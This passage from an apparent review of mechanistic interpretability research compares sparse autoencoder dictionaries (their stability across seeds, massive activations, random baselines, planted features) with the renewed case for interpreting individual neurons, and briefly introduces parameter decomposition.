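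### Different dictionary sizes

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether a large enough SAE would find a unique and complete set of features that can't be divided further. They trained eight SAEs, ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents, on the same layer of GPT-2 and compared them using a method they call stitching.

Stitching adds a latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked, and Leask and colleagues call it novel. If the reconstruction gets worse, the smaller SAE already had that information. For example, if the smaller SAE already reconstructs a feature correctly at strength 1, a second copy raises the strength to 2 and creates an error of 1. They call such latents reconstruction latents and can swap them with similar latents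 in the smaller SAE.

Testing every combination would take too long, so the researchers classified a GPT-2 latent as novel if its cosine similarity to every latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 were novel compared with the smallest. On inputs where one of these, a latent that responded to the phrase "make sure", was active, the smaller SAE's error was 0.59 higher than on other inputs, while the larger SAE's error was 0.29 higher.

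Larger SAEs can also combine features that smaller ones keep separate. Suppose a network represents three colors and three shapes. An SAE with six latents can represent a blue square by activating "blue" and "square". An SAE with nine can have a latent for every combination, so it needs to activate only one. The sparsity penalty favors the nine combinations, even though they add no information.

To look for combinations in a real dictionary, Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE, which is an SAE that reconstructs another SAE's decoder directions instead of a network's activations. They trained it on the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 SAE and gave it 2,304 meta-latents, of which about four were active for each direction. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for science, famous people, German things and words starting with a capital E, among others. Given descriptions of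 a latent's active meta-latents, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

The novel latents are good evidence that small dictionaries are incomplete, but the meta-SAE is weaker evidence that large dictionaries contain combinations. It explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, and the Einstein direction could overlap with "scientist" even if the network uses "Einstein" as a single feature.

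Leask and colleagues still think SAEs may be useful and recommend trying several sizes to find one that suits the task. Paulo and Belrose similarly treat a dictionary as a practical way to divide up the activations and don't expect it to be a complete list of what the model uses.

### What unstable latents have in common

A more detailed study of random seeds partly supports SAEs. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on one layer of GPT-2. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a latent with a similar decoder direction. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%.

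About 52% of the latents were stable and 10% were unstable. The average latent reappeared about 75% of the time. This is much more agreement than Paulo and Belrose found, probably because the dictionaries were smaller and the encoder directions didn't have to match.

Unstable latents also had less effect on the model. They were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable latents, so Gerasimov and colleagues switched off four times as many of them to compensate. This still harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than switching off stable latents did. Unstable latents more often responded to surface details such as parts of words.

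Individual unstable latents varied between seeds, but as a group they occupied similar regions of activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with 100 planted features in 32 dimensions. Eighty had unrelated directions, while the other 20 lay in one plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly with every seed, but latents for the other 20 reappeared only about 25% of the time. Many sets of directions can reconstruct the points in a plane, so each SAE learned a different set.

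Some seed dependence may therefore come from SAEs describing the same structure in different ways. This would also happen if a feature were a curve that SAEs could divide in several ways. But the region that unstable latents occupy in GPT-2 has an effective dimension of roughly 450–500 out of 768 (59–65%), so some overlap between seeds is unsurprising. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that different descriptions of the same structure explain every unstable latent.

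They also made a dictionary more reproducible by pooling the latents from several SAEs, removing near-duplicates and keeping the ones that reappeared most often. After brief further training, the resulting SAE reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary one.

The training objective strongly affects stability. In the same GPT-2 layer, 81% of latents in an SAE trained with an L1 penalty were stable and only 0.3% were unstable, but the SAE explained less variance than a TopK SAE (0.83 compared with 0.89). Stability alone isn't a good reason to prefer the L1 penalty, because the penalty also produced thousands of false "chat-only" latents in crosscoders.

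A latent's effect on the model can also depend on how researchers trained the SAE. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, studied latents that respond to a single word. Switching one off usually made the model less likely to predict that word. But in the Llama Scope collection of SAEs, the word returned to within twice its original rank among the model's predictions 96–98% of the time.

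### More training data

Longer training reduces instability but does not eliminate it. In Gerasimov and colleagues' experiments, the unstable share leveled off at around 8% after 10 billion tokens. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) studied how much data an SAE needs before its latents stabilize by comparing SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million activations with a reference trained on 500 million.

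They used two standards. A latent has a counterpart if matching by encoder and matching by decoder give it the same partner in the reference SAE. It is a strict match if both cosine similarities are also at least 0.7. These are the results for Gemma 2 2B:

| SAE design | Activations | Counterpart | Strict match |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
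| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |
| ReLU | 5 million | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| ReLU | 25 million | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85.3% | 47.3% |

Reconstruction and several other benchmark scores were often close to the reference after 25–50 million activations. A researcher could therefore stop training when these scores level off, even though the latents are still changing.

Some of the agreement in the table may come from the SAEs' starting weights rather than the data. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues give, both latents have the same index in their dictionaries. This would be extremely unlikely if the SAEs had started from different random weights, so they probably started from the same ones. The percentages could be lower with independent seeds.

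Ghosh and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, an SAE trained on a fixed fraction of the data and one trained on all of it will converge on the same latents as the data grows. The main conditions are that the training objective has only one best dictionary, apart from the order of its latents, and that training finds it. If two different dictionaries are equally good, more data doesn't determine which one training finds.

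### Massive activations

Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that unstable latents matter little has an important exception. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) ranked latents by how much switching each one off worsened the model's predictions. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important latents had no match in another training run, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random.

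The cause is massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few dimensions at a few positions in the text. They can make a single direction account for up to 99.9% of the variance in a layer. An SAE has to reconstruct this direction accurately, but it can do so in many ways.

Suppose the dominant direction is (1, 0) and the activation is (10, 0). One latent along (1, 0) can reconstruct it at strength 10. Two latents along (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) can too, each at strength 8.33, because their vertical parts cancel. TopK doesn't favor either solution as long as it has room for both latents, so different seeds can produce different solutions. Switching off the latent along (0.6, 0.8) leaves (5, −6.67), far from the original activation. The latent therefore looks important, even though it is an arbitrary piece of the dominant direction.

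Delisle and Tan fixed this by removing the dominant direction before training the SAE and adding it back to the reconstruction. In the affected models, the share of the top 50 latents that reappeared in another run rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Researchers can get a similar improvement with an existing SAE by excluding from the ranking any latents partly aligned with the dominant direction.

The dominant direction also inflates explained variance. One SAE explained 99.96% of the variance in a layer of Qwen 2.5 7B, but only 67% of the variance outside the dominant direction.

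These results matter more for importance rankings than for whole dictionaries. The misleading latents make up only about 1% of a dictionary, and across all latents, the more important ones are slightly more reproducible, which is consistent with Gerasimov and colleagues' averages. Even with the dominant direction removed, only 44–68% of all latents reappeared in another run, so most of the disagreement between seeds must have other causes.

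Delisle and Tan also show that agreement between seeds doesn't settle which features are real. In the example above, the single latent has a total strength of 10 and the pair has a total of 16.67, so an L1 penalty favors the single latent. When they added this penalty to TopK on GPT-2, the share of the top 50 latents that reappeared rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in L0 or reconstruction error. But 73% of the top 50 were still only partly aligned with the dominant direction, and the number of partly aligned latents in the dictionary rose from 65 to 1,307. These could be real features that overlap with the dominant direction, or pieces of it that every seed now divides the same way.

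### SAEs trained on random networks

Researchers can also test a dictionary by comparing it with one that can't contain anything the network learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on ordinary Pythia models and on copies with random weights. They then had a language model explain each latent and use the explanation to judge which tokens had activated the latent.

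The interpretability scores for the trained and random networks overlapped for the largest model, which had 6.9 billion parameters. Their reconstruction scores were often similar too. But among the smallest models, the random networks scored lower on interpretability than the trained ones.

A random network can produce interpretable latents because its input already has structure. Suppose a token's vector is a sparse combination f₁d₁ + f₂d₂. Multiplying it by a random matrix *W* gives

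f₁Wd₁ + f₂Wd₂

The strengths are the same even though the directions have changed, so an SAE may still separate the two parts. The nonlinear steps in a real network make this less exact, but Heap and colleagues found in toy experiments that random networks can preserve sparse structure and may add to it. When they instead gave each occurrence of a token a new random vector, which removes any consistent pattern, interpretability fell to near chance.

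This control casts doubt on the interpretability score more than on the dictionaries. If the score is nearly the same for a random network, it can't show that an SAE has found something the trained network learned. The SAE may still have done so, and Heap and colleagues say their results don't rule this out.

Other measures do separate trained networks from random ones. Heap and colleagues found that latents from random networks mostly respond to one or a few tokens, while latents from trained networks respond to a wider range in later layers. They also cite earlier work in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained chess models than in random ones. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a random copy of GPT-2, the share of stable latents fell sharply, although latents could still get high interpretability scores. Stability therefore depends on something the network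 has learned, but it doesn't show that each stable latent is a correct feature.

### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network and randomized part of the SAE instead. They had noticed that one SAE's explained variance reached 0.80 after only 5% of training, close to its final value of 0.86, while most of its decoder directions were still near their random starting points. This suggested that an SAE might score well without learning many new directions. They tested three baselines:

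- **Frozen decoder.** The latents' directions are random and fixed, but the encoder learns when to use them.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** The directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.
- **Frozen encoder.** The encoder's directions are random and fixed, so training can only adjust the thresholds and the decoder.

They report that these baselines match fully trained SAEs, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. The probing test checks how well a single latent identifies a known concept, such as the language of a text. The editing test changes one fact about a subject and checks whether others stay the same. For example, an edit might change the model's answer for the country Paris is in to Japan, while its answer for the language Parisians speak stays French.

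However, the probing and editing figures come from different baselines. These are the average scores for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, over three seeds:

| Measure | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Probing, one latent | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Probing, five latents | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
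| Editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The frozen decoder came close to the trained SAE on probing but did much worse on editing. Its editing score of 0.55 is only slightly above the roughly 0.5 expected from an edit that does nothing, because the score averages how often the edit changes the intended fact and how often it preserves the others. On a later layer of Gemma and on Llama 3 8B, even the fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51–0.53, so a tie between frozen and trained dictionaries there is weak evidence about their quality.

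The soft-frozen decoder matched the trained SAE on editing, but it isn't very random. A direction that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can also have a similarity of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that starting point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Training can therefore move a soft-frozen latent a good part of the way toward a real feature.

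Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that any soft-frozen latent could reach a similarity of 0.8 with an arbitrary feature is below 10⁻³¹⁵. But a latent may not need to be that close to do well on these tests. The team also tightened the limit from 0.8 to 0.95, which allows a latent a similarity of at most 0.31 with a direction perpendicular to its starting one. Probing scores fell only from 0.66 to 0.64, and editing scores from 0.73 to 0.68. These small drops are better evidence that mostly random directions can easily pass the tests.

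The frozen decoder baseline can score well on probing because probing uses only the latents' strengths, which its fully trained encoder computes. Probing therefore can't tell whether the decoder directions are right. The frozen encoder is a stronger challenge to the test because it scored 0.64 with random encoder directions, where chance is 0.50. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that among tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by luck.

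Tests of single latents may be unfair to SAEs if latents represent features in groups. Korznikov and colleagues respond to this objection with the five-latent probing test, where the best baseline in each comparison was only 3–8% behind the trained SAE. They also argue that individual latents must be meaningful for the usual applications, because researchers label and change latents one at a time.

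The trained SAEs still did significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons, so "match" overstates the result. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of current evaluations, not a verdict against SAEs, and recommend running the baselines alongside any new SAE design. Massive activations probably don't explain their results on Gemma 2 2B, because Delisle and Tan found that its most important latents were already highly reproducible.

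### Recovering 3,200 planted features

Korznikov and colleagues tested dictionaries more directly, by comparing them with known features that had been planted. When some features were much more common than others, all four dictionary designs explained similar amounts of variance, but TopK missed more than half of the features, and BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka missed more than 90%.

Features vary widely in frequency, which helps explain why the score barely reflects the many missing ones. The most common features were active on about 1 in 16 inputs and the rarest on about 1 in 300,000. Missing a rare feature adds almost nothing to the average reconstruction error, so an SAE can miss thousands of them and still score well.

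BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka also failed when every feature was equally common, so rarity isn't the only problem. TopK found nearly all the features in the same test. The features were independent, so hedging between correlated features can't explain the failure. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK did better because it strictly limits the number of active latents on every input, which leaves less room for other solutions.

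The researchers also suggest that TopK succeeded on the planted data only because that data is simple. Their evidence is that TopK's frozen baselines scored close to the trained version on Gemma 2 2B. But this evidence relies on the same metrics that the baseline results give reason to doubt. Real networks may still differ from the planted data in important ways, such as having correlated or curved features.

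The planted results are also a reason not to use stability to choose an SAE design. TopK recovered far more planted features than JumpReLU, but Gerasimov and colleagues found that JumpReLU had fewer unstable latents on GPT-2. The two studies used different data, so they don't directly contradict each other, but the more reproducible design may not be the more accurate one.

Low recovery may depend on the training settings as well as the design. Korznikov and colleagues tested the same four designs on SynthSAEBench, the larger set of artificial activations that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built with correlated features. With 20 latents active, the average similarity between a planted feature and its closest latent was 0.64 for TopK and 0.31 for Matryoshka, the lowest of the four. But Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had found that Matryoshka SAEs matched the planted features best on the same benchmark.

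## The cat-and-car neuron and the return to neurons

Neurons avoid some of the problems of sparse dictionaries because they are already part of the network and don't change with the random seed or size of an SAE. Researchers moved away from neurons because many seemed to respond to unrelated things, and the cat-and-car neuron in an image model became the standard example. In October 2026, one of the researchers who had made that neuron famous argued that they had misread it.

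### How the neuron became standard evidence

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) described a neuron in InceptionV1, Google's 2014 image classifier, that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They rejected the idea that these share some subtle feature, because the images they generated to excite the neuron as strongly as possible showed eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts.

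Olah and colleagues also proposed a reason for such mixing. A middle layer of InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects cars by combining windows, a car body and wheels. In the next layer, the car signal seemed to spread across several neurons that mostly detected dogs. The network already had a clean car neuron, so the mixing didn't look like a failure to tell cars from dogs. They called it superposition, and suggested that the network can save neurons this way because cars and dogs rarely appear in the same place.

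The cat-and-car neuron became a common example for introducing the problem, including to general readers in Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*. Neurons in language models seemed no easier to interpret. When Bricken and colleagues rated the neurons of their one-layer model for interpretability in 2023, the median score was 0 out of 14, and they concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding.

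### A detector of V shapes

Nick Cammarata, a co-author of *Zoom In*, looked at the neuron's images again and asked what single thing they might show. His answer was a V shape, which appears both in a cat's pointed face and in the front of a car seen at an angle.

The label "cats and cars" doesn't predict how the neuron responds to several things that are neither. Predicting such responses is a better test of a label than fitting examples people already know about, which is weak evidence. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that pool-table corners and bullet-train noses also excite the neuron. It fires for foxes' faces but not for a Dobermann's face or a snail's shell, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that V-shaped flames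 excite it and rounded shapes inhibit it.

The V shape may still be only part of the description. On October 30, according to Head Topics, Cammarata revised his essay to clarify that the neuron does detect cats and cars, which share the V shape. Cat legs, which were on the original list, are also harder to describe as a V. Researchers could measure how much of the neuron's response the shape explains by comparing its responses to a plain drawing of a V, a cat's face and a cat's face with a rounded outline.

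Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair had already looked at shapes instead of objects in 2018. In *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, they tested single units of an image classifier much as physiologists test cells in an animal's visual system. Many units responded to a particular curvature in an object's boundary, wherever the object was in the image. In an essay quoted by Mowshowitz, Cammarata counts more than a hundred InceptionV1 neurons that detect a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects. He recommends trying to describe a neuron without using any group of nouns.

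### The car circuit and the retrained models

For a neuron with several meanings to count as superposition, a later part of the network has to separate those meanings again. Suppose a car adds 1 to each of three dog neurons, while a dog activates only one of them at strength 1. A later neuron that adds up the three and fires only when the total exceeds 2 would recover "car". In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata reports that nothing in InceptionV1 combines the dog neurons in this way. He now considers the circuit a case of ordinary generalization and composition. For example, a neuron for a pose that dogs and cars share could usefully take the car neuron as an input.

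He also never saw another circuit like it, and he knows of no other published example. This removes much of the original evidence for superposition in InceptionV1. The toy networks of Elhage, Hume and colleagues still show that a network can store five features in two dimensions, but we don't know how often large trained networks do the same.

Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret, which was a further reason for pessimism. Cammarata blames weak tools and an architecture that overloaded the late layers. He retrained the model with later architectural improvements, using the same number of neurons and the same training data, and found 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. He found that neurons in smaller networks represent broader concepts, such as many kinds of car, where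 a larger network has neurons for specific cars. Superposition predicts instead that each neuron in a smaller network will represent more unrelated things.

The improved model is a different network, so its clean neurons don't show what the original ones were doing. Cammarata also retrained the original architecture and followed the least legible neurons he could find. They seemed to grow from one concept into neighboring ones, a pattern he calls recursive generalization. His example from a language model is a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

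Under superposition, features should share a neuron if they rarely occur together, whether or not they are related. Under recursive generalization, a new meaning should be related to an older one and appear later in training. The order of appearance is important evidence because a long enough chain of associations can link almost any two concepts after the fact.

In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) had people compare neurons with dictionary features in existing image models. People found the dictionary features easier to interpret, especially in the deepest layers. This is compatible with Cammarata's view that deep layers learned badly in older architectures, but it means dictionaries may still be the better tool for those models.

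### Why 1.7% and 90% are not comparable

Much of the excitement was about language models, where the share of interpretable neurons appeared to have risen from 1.7% to about 90%.

The lower figure comes from a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023. GPT-4 wrote an explanation of each neuron in GPT-2 XL, then used only that explanation to predict the neuron's activation on each token. The score was based on the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Only 1.7% of neurons scored above 0.7, which corresponds to explaining about half the variance. The test passages included some that activated the neuron especially strongly. On random passages alone, the share fell to about 0.2%.

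The higher figure comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

A pole is half of a neuron's range. Many recent models, including Qwen3, compute a neuron's activation by multiplying two numbers:

a = SiLU(g) × u

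Both *g*, called the gate, and *u* are weighted sums of the residual stream. SiLU(g) = g/(1 + e⁻ᵍ) is close to *g* when *g* is large and positive, and close to zero when *g* is large and negative. If *g* is 3, SiLU(g) is about 2.86, so the activation *a* = SiLU(g) × u is 5.7 when *u* is 2 and −5.7 when *u* is −2. The neuron then adds *aw* to the residual stream, where *w* is a fixed vector. Positive and negative activations therefore move the residual stream in opposite directions, and Cammarata counts them separately.

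This makes the figure higher than a count of whole neurons would be. If each pole independently had a 90% chance of having one main job, only 81% of neurons would have two such poles. Even those neurons could do one job when positive and an unrelated one when negative.

Rechecking the older model helps separate the causes of the increase. Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata used current AI tools to examine a random sample of 500 GPT-2 XL neurons and judged about 70% of them to have one main meaning. The margin of error for a sample of that size is about four percentage points.

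| | 2023 score | 2026 recheck | 2026 audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 XL | GPT-2 XL | Qwen3-32B |
| Unit | Neuron | Neuron | Pole |
| Standard | Explanation predicts activations | One main meaning | One main job, offshoots allowed |
| Share that meets it | 1.7% | About 70% | Roughly 90% |

Most of the increase occurred without any change in the model, so it must come from better tools and a different standard. Mowshowitz also warns that the figures before and after the jump are not directly comparable. The rest of the increase, from 70% to 90%, could come from a cleaner model or from counting poles.

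### Circuits made of neurons

Researchers can also test neurons without rating their meanings, by counting how many a circuit needs. A circuit is a set of units that together produce a particular behavior. To find one, researchers estimate how much each unit affects the output, keep the units with the largest effects and neutralize the rest. Suppose the full model prefers "are" to "is" by 4 logits, and has no preference when every unit is neutralized. A circuit that produces a preference of 3.6 logits is 90% faithful. If networks scatter each feature across many neurons, a faithful circuit made of neurons should need far more units than one made of SAE latents.

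Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that their neuron circuits were about as small and as faithful as circuits made of SAE latents. They used the activations inside the MLP layer instead of the layer's output. The output is the sum of the neurons' *aw* vectors, so its coordinates are those of the residual stream and don't correspond to neurons.

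About 100 neurons were enough to control whether the model made a verb agree with its subject. Arora and colleagues found small groups of neurons for individual steps in questions that required going from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, and they could change the answer by changing those groups. Similarly, Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons for addition in Llama 3.1 8B.

A small circuit shows that few neurons matter for one behavior, but those neurons could still have more than one meaning, since a neuron with two unrelated functions could belong to two small circuits.

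### Removing weak activations

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is a more systematic follow-up to Cammarata's essay. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which only some of the MLP blocks process each token. Cammarata is one of the paper's five co-authors, who all work at Goodfire, so this isn't independent confirmation.

They first tested whether weak activations matter. On each pass through the model, they removed the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in those blocks, and the language-model loss rose by 2.9%. Neurons had most of their effect when their activations were above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

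This result was not guaranteed. Suppose 100 neurons have an activation of 5, 9,900 have an activation of 0.1, and all their output vectors have length 1. If the vectors point in unrelated directions, the strong neurons' contributions sum to a vector of length about 50, and the weak neurons' to one of length about 10. If the vectors within each group all point the same way, the lengths are 500 and 990, so the weak neurons contribute more. The removal experiment is evidence that the weak neurons' contributions mostly don't add up like this.

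However, the loss is an average over a lot of text and can hide damage to particular abilities. Reasoning apparently suffered more than one would expect from the 2.9%, because Tigges and colleagues also describe restoring it with "double-negative" activations, where *g* and *u* are both negative. These activations are usually small because SiLU never falls below about −0.28.

A description that covers only strong activations could miss superposition in the weak ones. Researchers once designed an activation function to discourage superposition and make neurons easier to interpret. It hurt the model's performance until they added a normalization step, but they suspected that this step let superposition back in through small activations.

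### Predicting what a neuron will do

Tigges and colleagues next traced which earlier neurons drive a neuron's strong activations and which later neurons use them. They grouped activations with similar connections into modes. Most neurons had either a single mode or one with a far larger causal effect than the others. A neuron that responds to Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes.

AI agents then wrote descriptions of the neurons, which the researchers tested in three ways:

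- **Detection.** Given a description, a judge model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.
- **Simulation.** A model predicted the neuron's activation token by token in passages where it fires strongly. Using these predictions in place of the switched-off neuron repaired 73% of the damage that was possible to repair.
- **Synthesis.** The agents wrote text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

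The synthesis test is impressive because it uses new text, but it shows only that the description covers something that activates the neuron. The description could still leave out other things that activate it, or exceptions like the SAE latent's failure on "short".

Random text also makes the detection test fairly easy. Suppose a neuron fires strongly on 100 of 100,000 passages, and the judge misclassifies 5% of those passages and 5% of the rest. It will flag 95 of the 100 but also 4,995 others, so the neuron will fire strongly on fewer than 2% of the flagged passages. Passages that match the description but don't activate the neuron would be a harder test.

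The simulation test comes closest to measuring whether a description is complete, because it compares strengths and not just yes-or-no answers. Its 73% is a share of the loss increase that can be repaired. If switching off a neuron raises the loss by 0.010 and at most 0.008 of that can be repaired, the simulation would repair about 0.0058. The test also applies only when the neuron is strongly active, where Tigges and colleagues find descriptions most precise.

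### What a neuron adds to the output

Most of these descriptions start from the text that activates a neuron, which can make a simple function look complicated. For example, Cammarata found that seemingly unrelated activations of a "Titanic" neuron often occurred where the next word was "boat". His tool had missed the connection because it analyzed only the preceding text.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, instead judge neurons by what they add to the residual stream. Their example is a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that fires for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the Gospel writer John. The inputs are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the model more likely to output "John". The name doesn't appear in an automated description of the neuron's inputs.

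To read a neuron's output vector *w*, they use a method called the J-lens. An older and simpler method is the logit lens. Hugging Face's *J-Space* explains that the logit lens converts an intermediate activation directly into token scores, as if all the later layers added nothing. The J-lens includes the later layers' average effect. As Elie, in *J-space, open models*, describes it, researchers change the residual stream slightly at one layer, record how the final layer changes, and average the results over many prompts and positions. This gives a matrix *J* for that layer. The token scores for a neuron are then

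U J w

where *U* is the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activation into logits. For a negative activation, the scores change sign. In the "John" neuron, only the negative pole occurs with the gate open, so its contribution is in the direction of −*w*.

Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions, with "John" in the direction (1, 0) and "Luke" in the direction (0, 1). A neuron that adds (0.2, 1) appears to favor "Luke". But if the later layers on average turn (0, 1) into (2, 0.5) and leave (1, 0) unchanged, the neuron's final effect is (2.2, 0.5), which favors "John".

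A neuron's output vector can change only in strength and sign. If the neuron responds to two unrelated inputs, it either adds something useful to both, such as "John", or adds two unrelated concepts together every time. The second possibility is the problem, and Shone and Dunlap found it in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

That figure concerns what neurons contribute rather than what activates them, so it is consistent with the old observation that neurons fire on unrelated inputs. The J-lens describes contributions through tokens, so it may miss concepts that no token names. It also relies on average effects, which may be wrong in a particular context. Shone and Dunlap checked their interpretations by switching neurons off and by moving the neurons' outputs to other layers. A neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.

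Facts are still spread across neurons. Researchers usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, although those neurons generally represented related concepts.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap tested neurons on practical tasks. Neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples, and they steered behavior about as well as trained methods. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviors in fine-tuned models. Each neuron in a fine-tuned model has an obvious counterpart in the base model, so researchers can compare the two models without a shared dictionary like the crosscoders that produced false chat-only features.

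### What counts as one concept

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objects that Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely. IBTimes UK reports that several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to Nanda.

Cammarata accepts that the percentages depend on which activations he counts. When he includes weak ones, a neuron for Donald Trump also responds to MAGA hats and people connected to Trump, and the Titanic neuron responds to other voyages and steam engines. He considers the exact number less important than why things share a neuron. If the meanings are related, a researcher can treat them as one group and doesn't have to untangle an arbitrary mixture.

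That reply depends on whether a neuron's modes are related, and people are good at finding relationships. It is easy to find a unifying label afterwards for the neuron for Colorado and tornadoes. The two words have similar spellings, and Colorado has tornadoes, so someone could use either fact to justify treating two modes as one concept. Tigges and colleagues largely avoid this problem by defining modes through the neuron's connections and treating similarity of meaning as a separate question. They also accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

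Some unifying labels are much harder to invent. In a case Mowshowitz quotes, Cammarata found a neuron that fired on "pr", some Bengali text and strings of apparently random characters in web addresses. The strings were in Base64, a standard way of encoding data as text, and decoded to words with "pr". When he translated the Bengali, it also gave words with "pr". Base64 decoding follows a fixed rule, which leaves little room to choose a convenient answer.

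### From neurons to the whole network

Other critics doubt that clean neurons would change much. *Media Monitor* (2026) summarizes several of their objections from an article in MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts of Stanford University thinks the essay is little more than a hunch and doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models, and thinks the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Nanda called it "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

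The November studies tested claims about neurons with interventions and predictions, which partly answers the charge that the essay is a hunch. They don't contradict Hilton, because the share of neurons with labels doesn't measure how much of a network's workings is understood. A researcher could label every neuron in a circuit and still not know what the circuit computes.

Nanda has a similar concern about completeness. In his deliberately odd example, reported by Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects could be harmless by itself but form part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a representation of socks. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, so it has about 47 billion pairs of neurons, before counting larger combinations.

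Even if every neuron has exactly one meaning, the neurons' contributions still mix in the residual stream. GPT-2 XL has 192 neurons for each of the stream's 1,600 dimensions, so their output vectors have to overlap. Researchers who study what attention heads read from the residual stream therefore still need a way to separate those contributions.

Cammarata agrees that some readers have taken his claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. More optimistically, he argues that understanding accumulates, because each explained neuron limits the possible explanations of the neurons connected to it. Explaining a whole network might therefore be easier than searching it for a vague concept such as deception. He also suggests that studying a network's own mechanisms might be most of what researchers need, but he calls this further idea highly speculative.

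### Decomposing weights instead of activations

Neurons and SAE latents are both ways to divide up a network's activity. Parameter decomposition instead divides up its weights, the numbers that training sets. It writes a network's weights *W* as a sum of components:

W = P₁ + P₂ + P₃ + …

Researchers train the components so that they add up to the original weights, as few as possible are necessary for any one input, and each is simple. A component can involve several neurons or only part of what one neuron does.

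Suppose a layer multiplies its input by a matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). This matrix is the sum of two simpler components, one with two rows of (1.5, 1.5) and the other with rows (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5). For the input (1, 1), the full matrix and the first component both give (3, 3), while the second gives (0, 0), so removing the second makes no difference. For (1, −1), only the second component matters. If the network mostly receives inputs of these two kinds, the components separate two operations that each use both output neurons.

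The components have to add up to the network's weights, which is a stricter requirement than reconstructing activations. But infinitely many sets of matrices have the same sum, so this requirement doesn't determine a unique decomposition. The choice among them depends on what researchers count as simple and on which inputs they use to test whether a component is necessary.

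## How often the true structure lay outside the hypotheses

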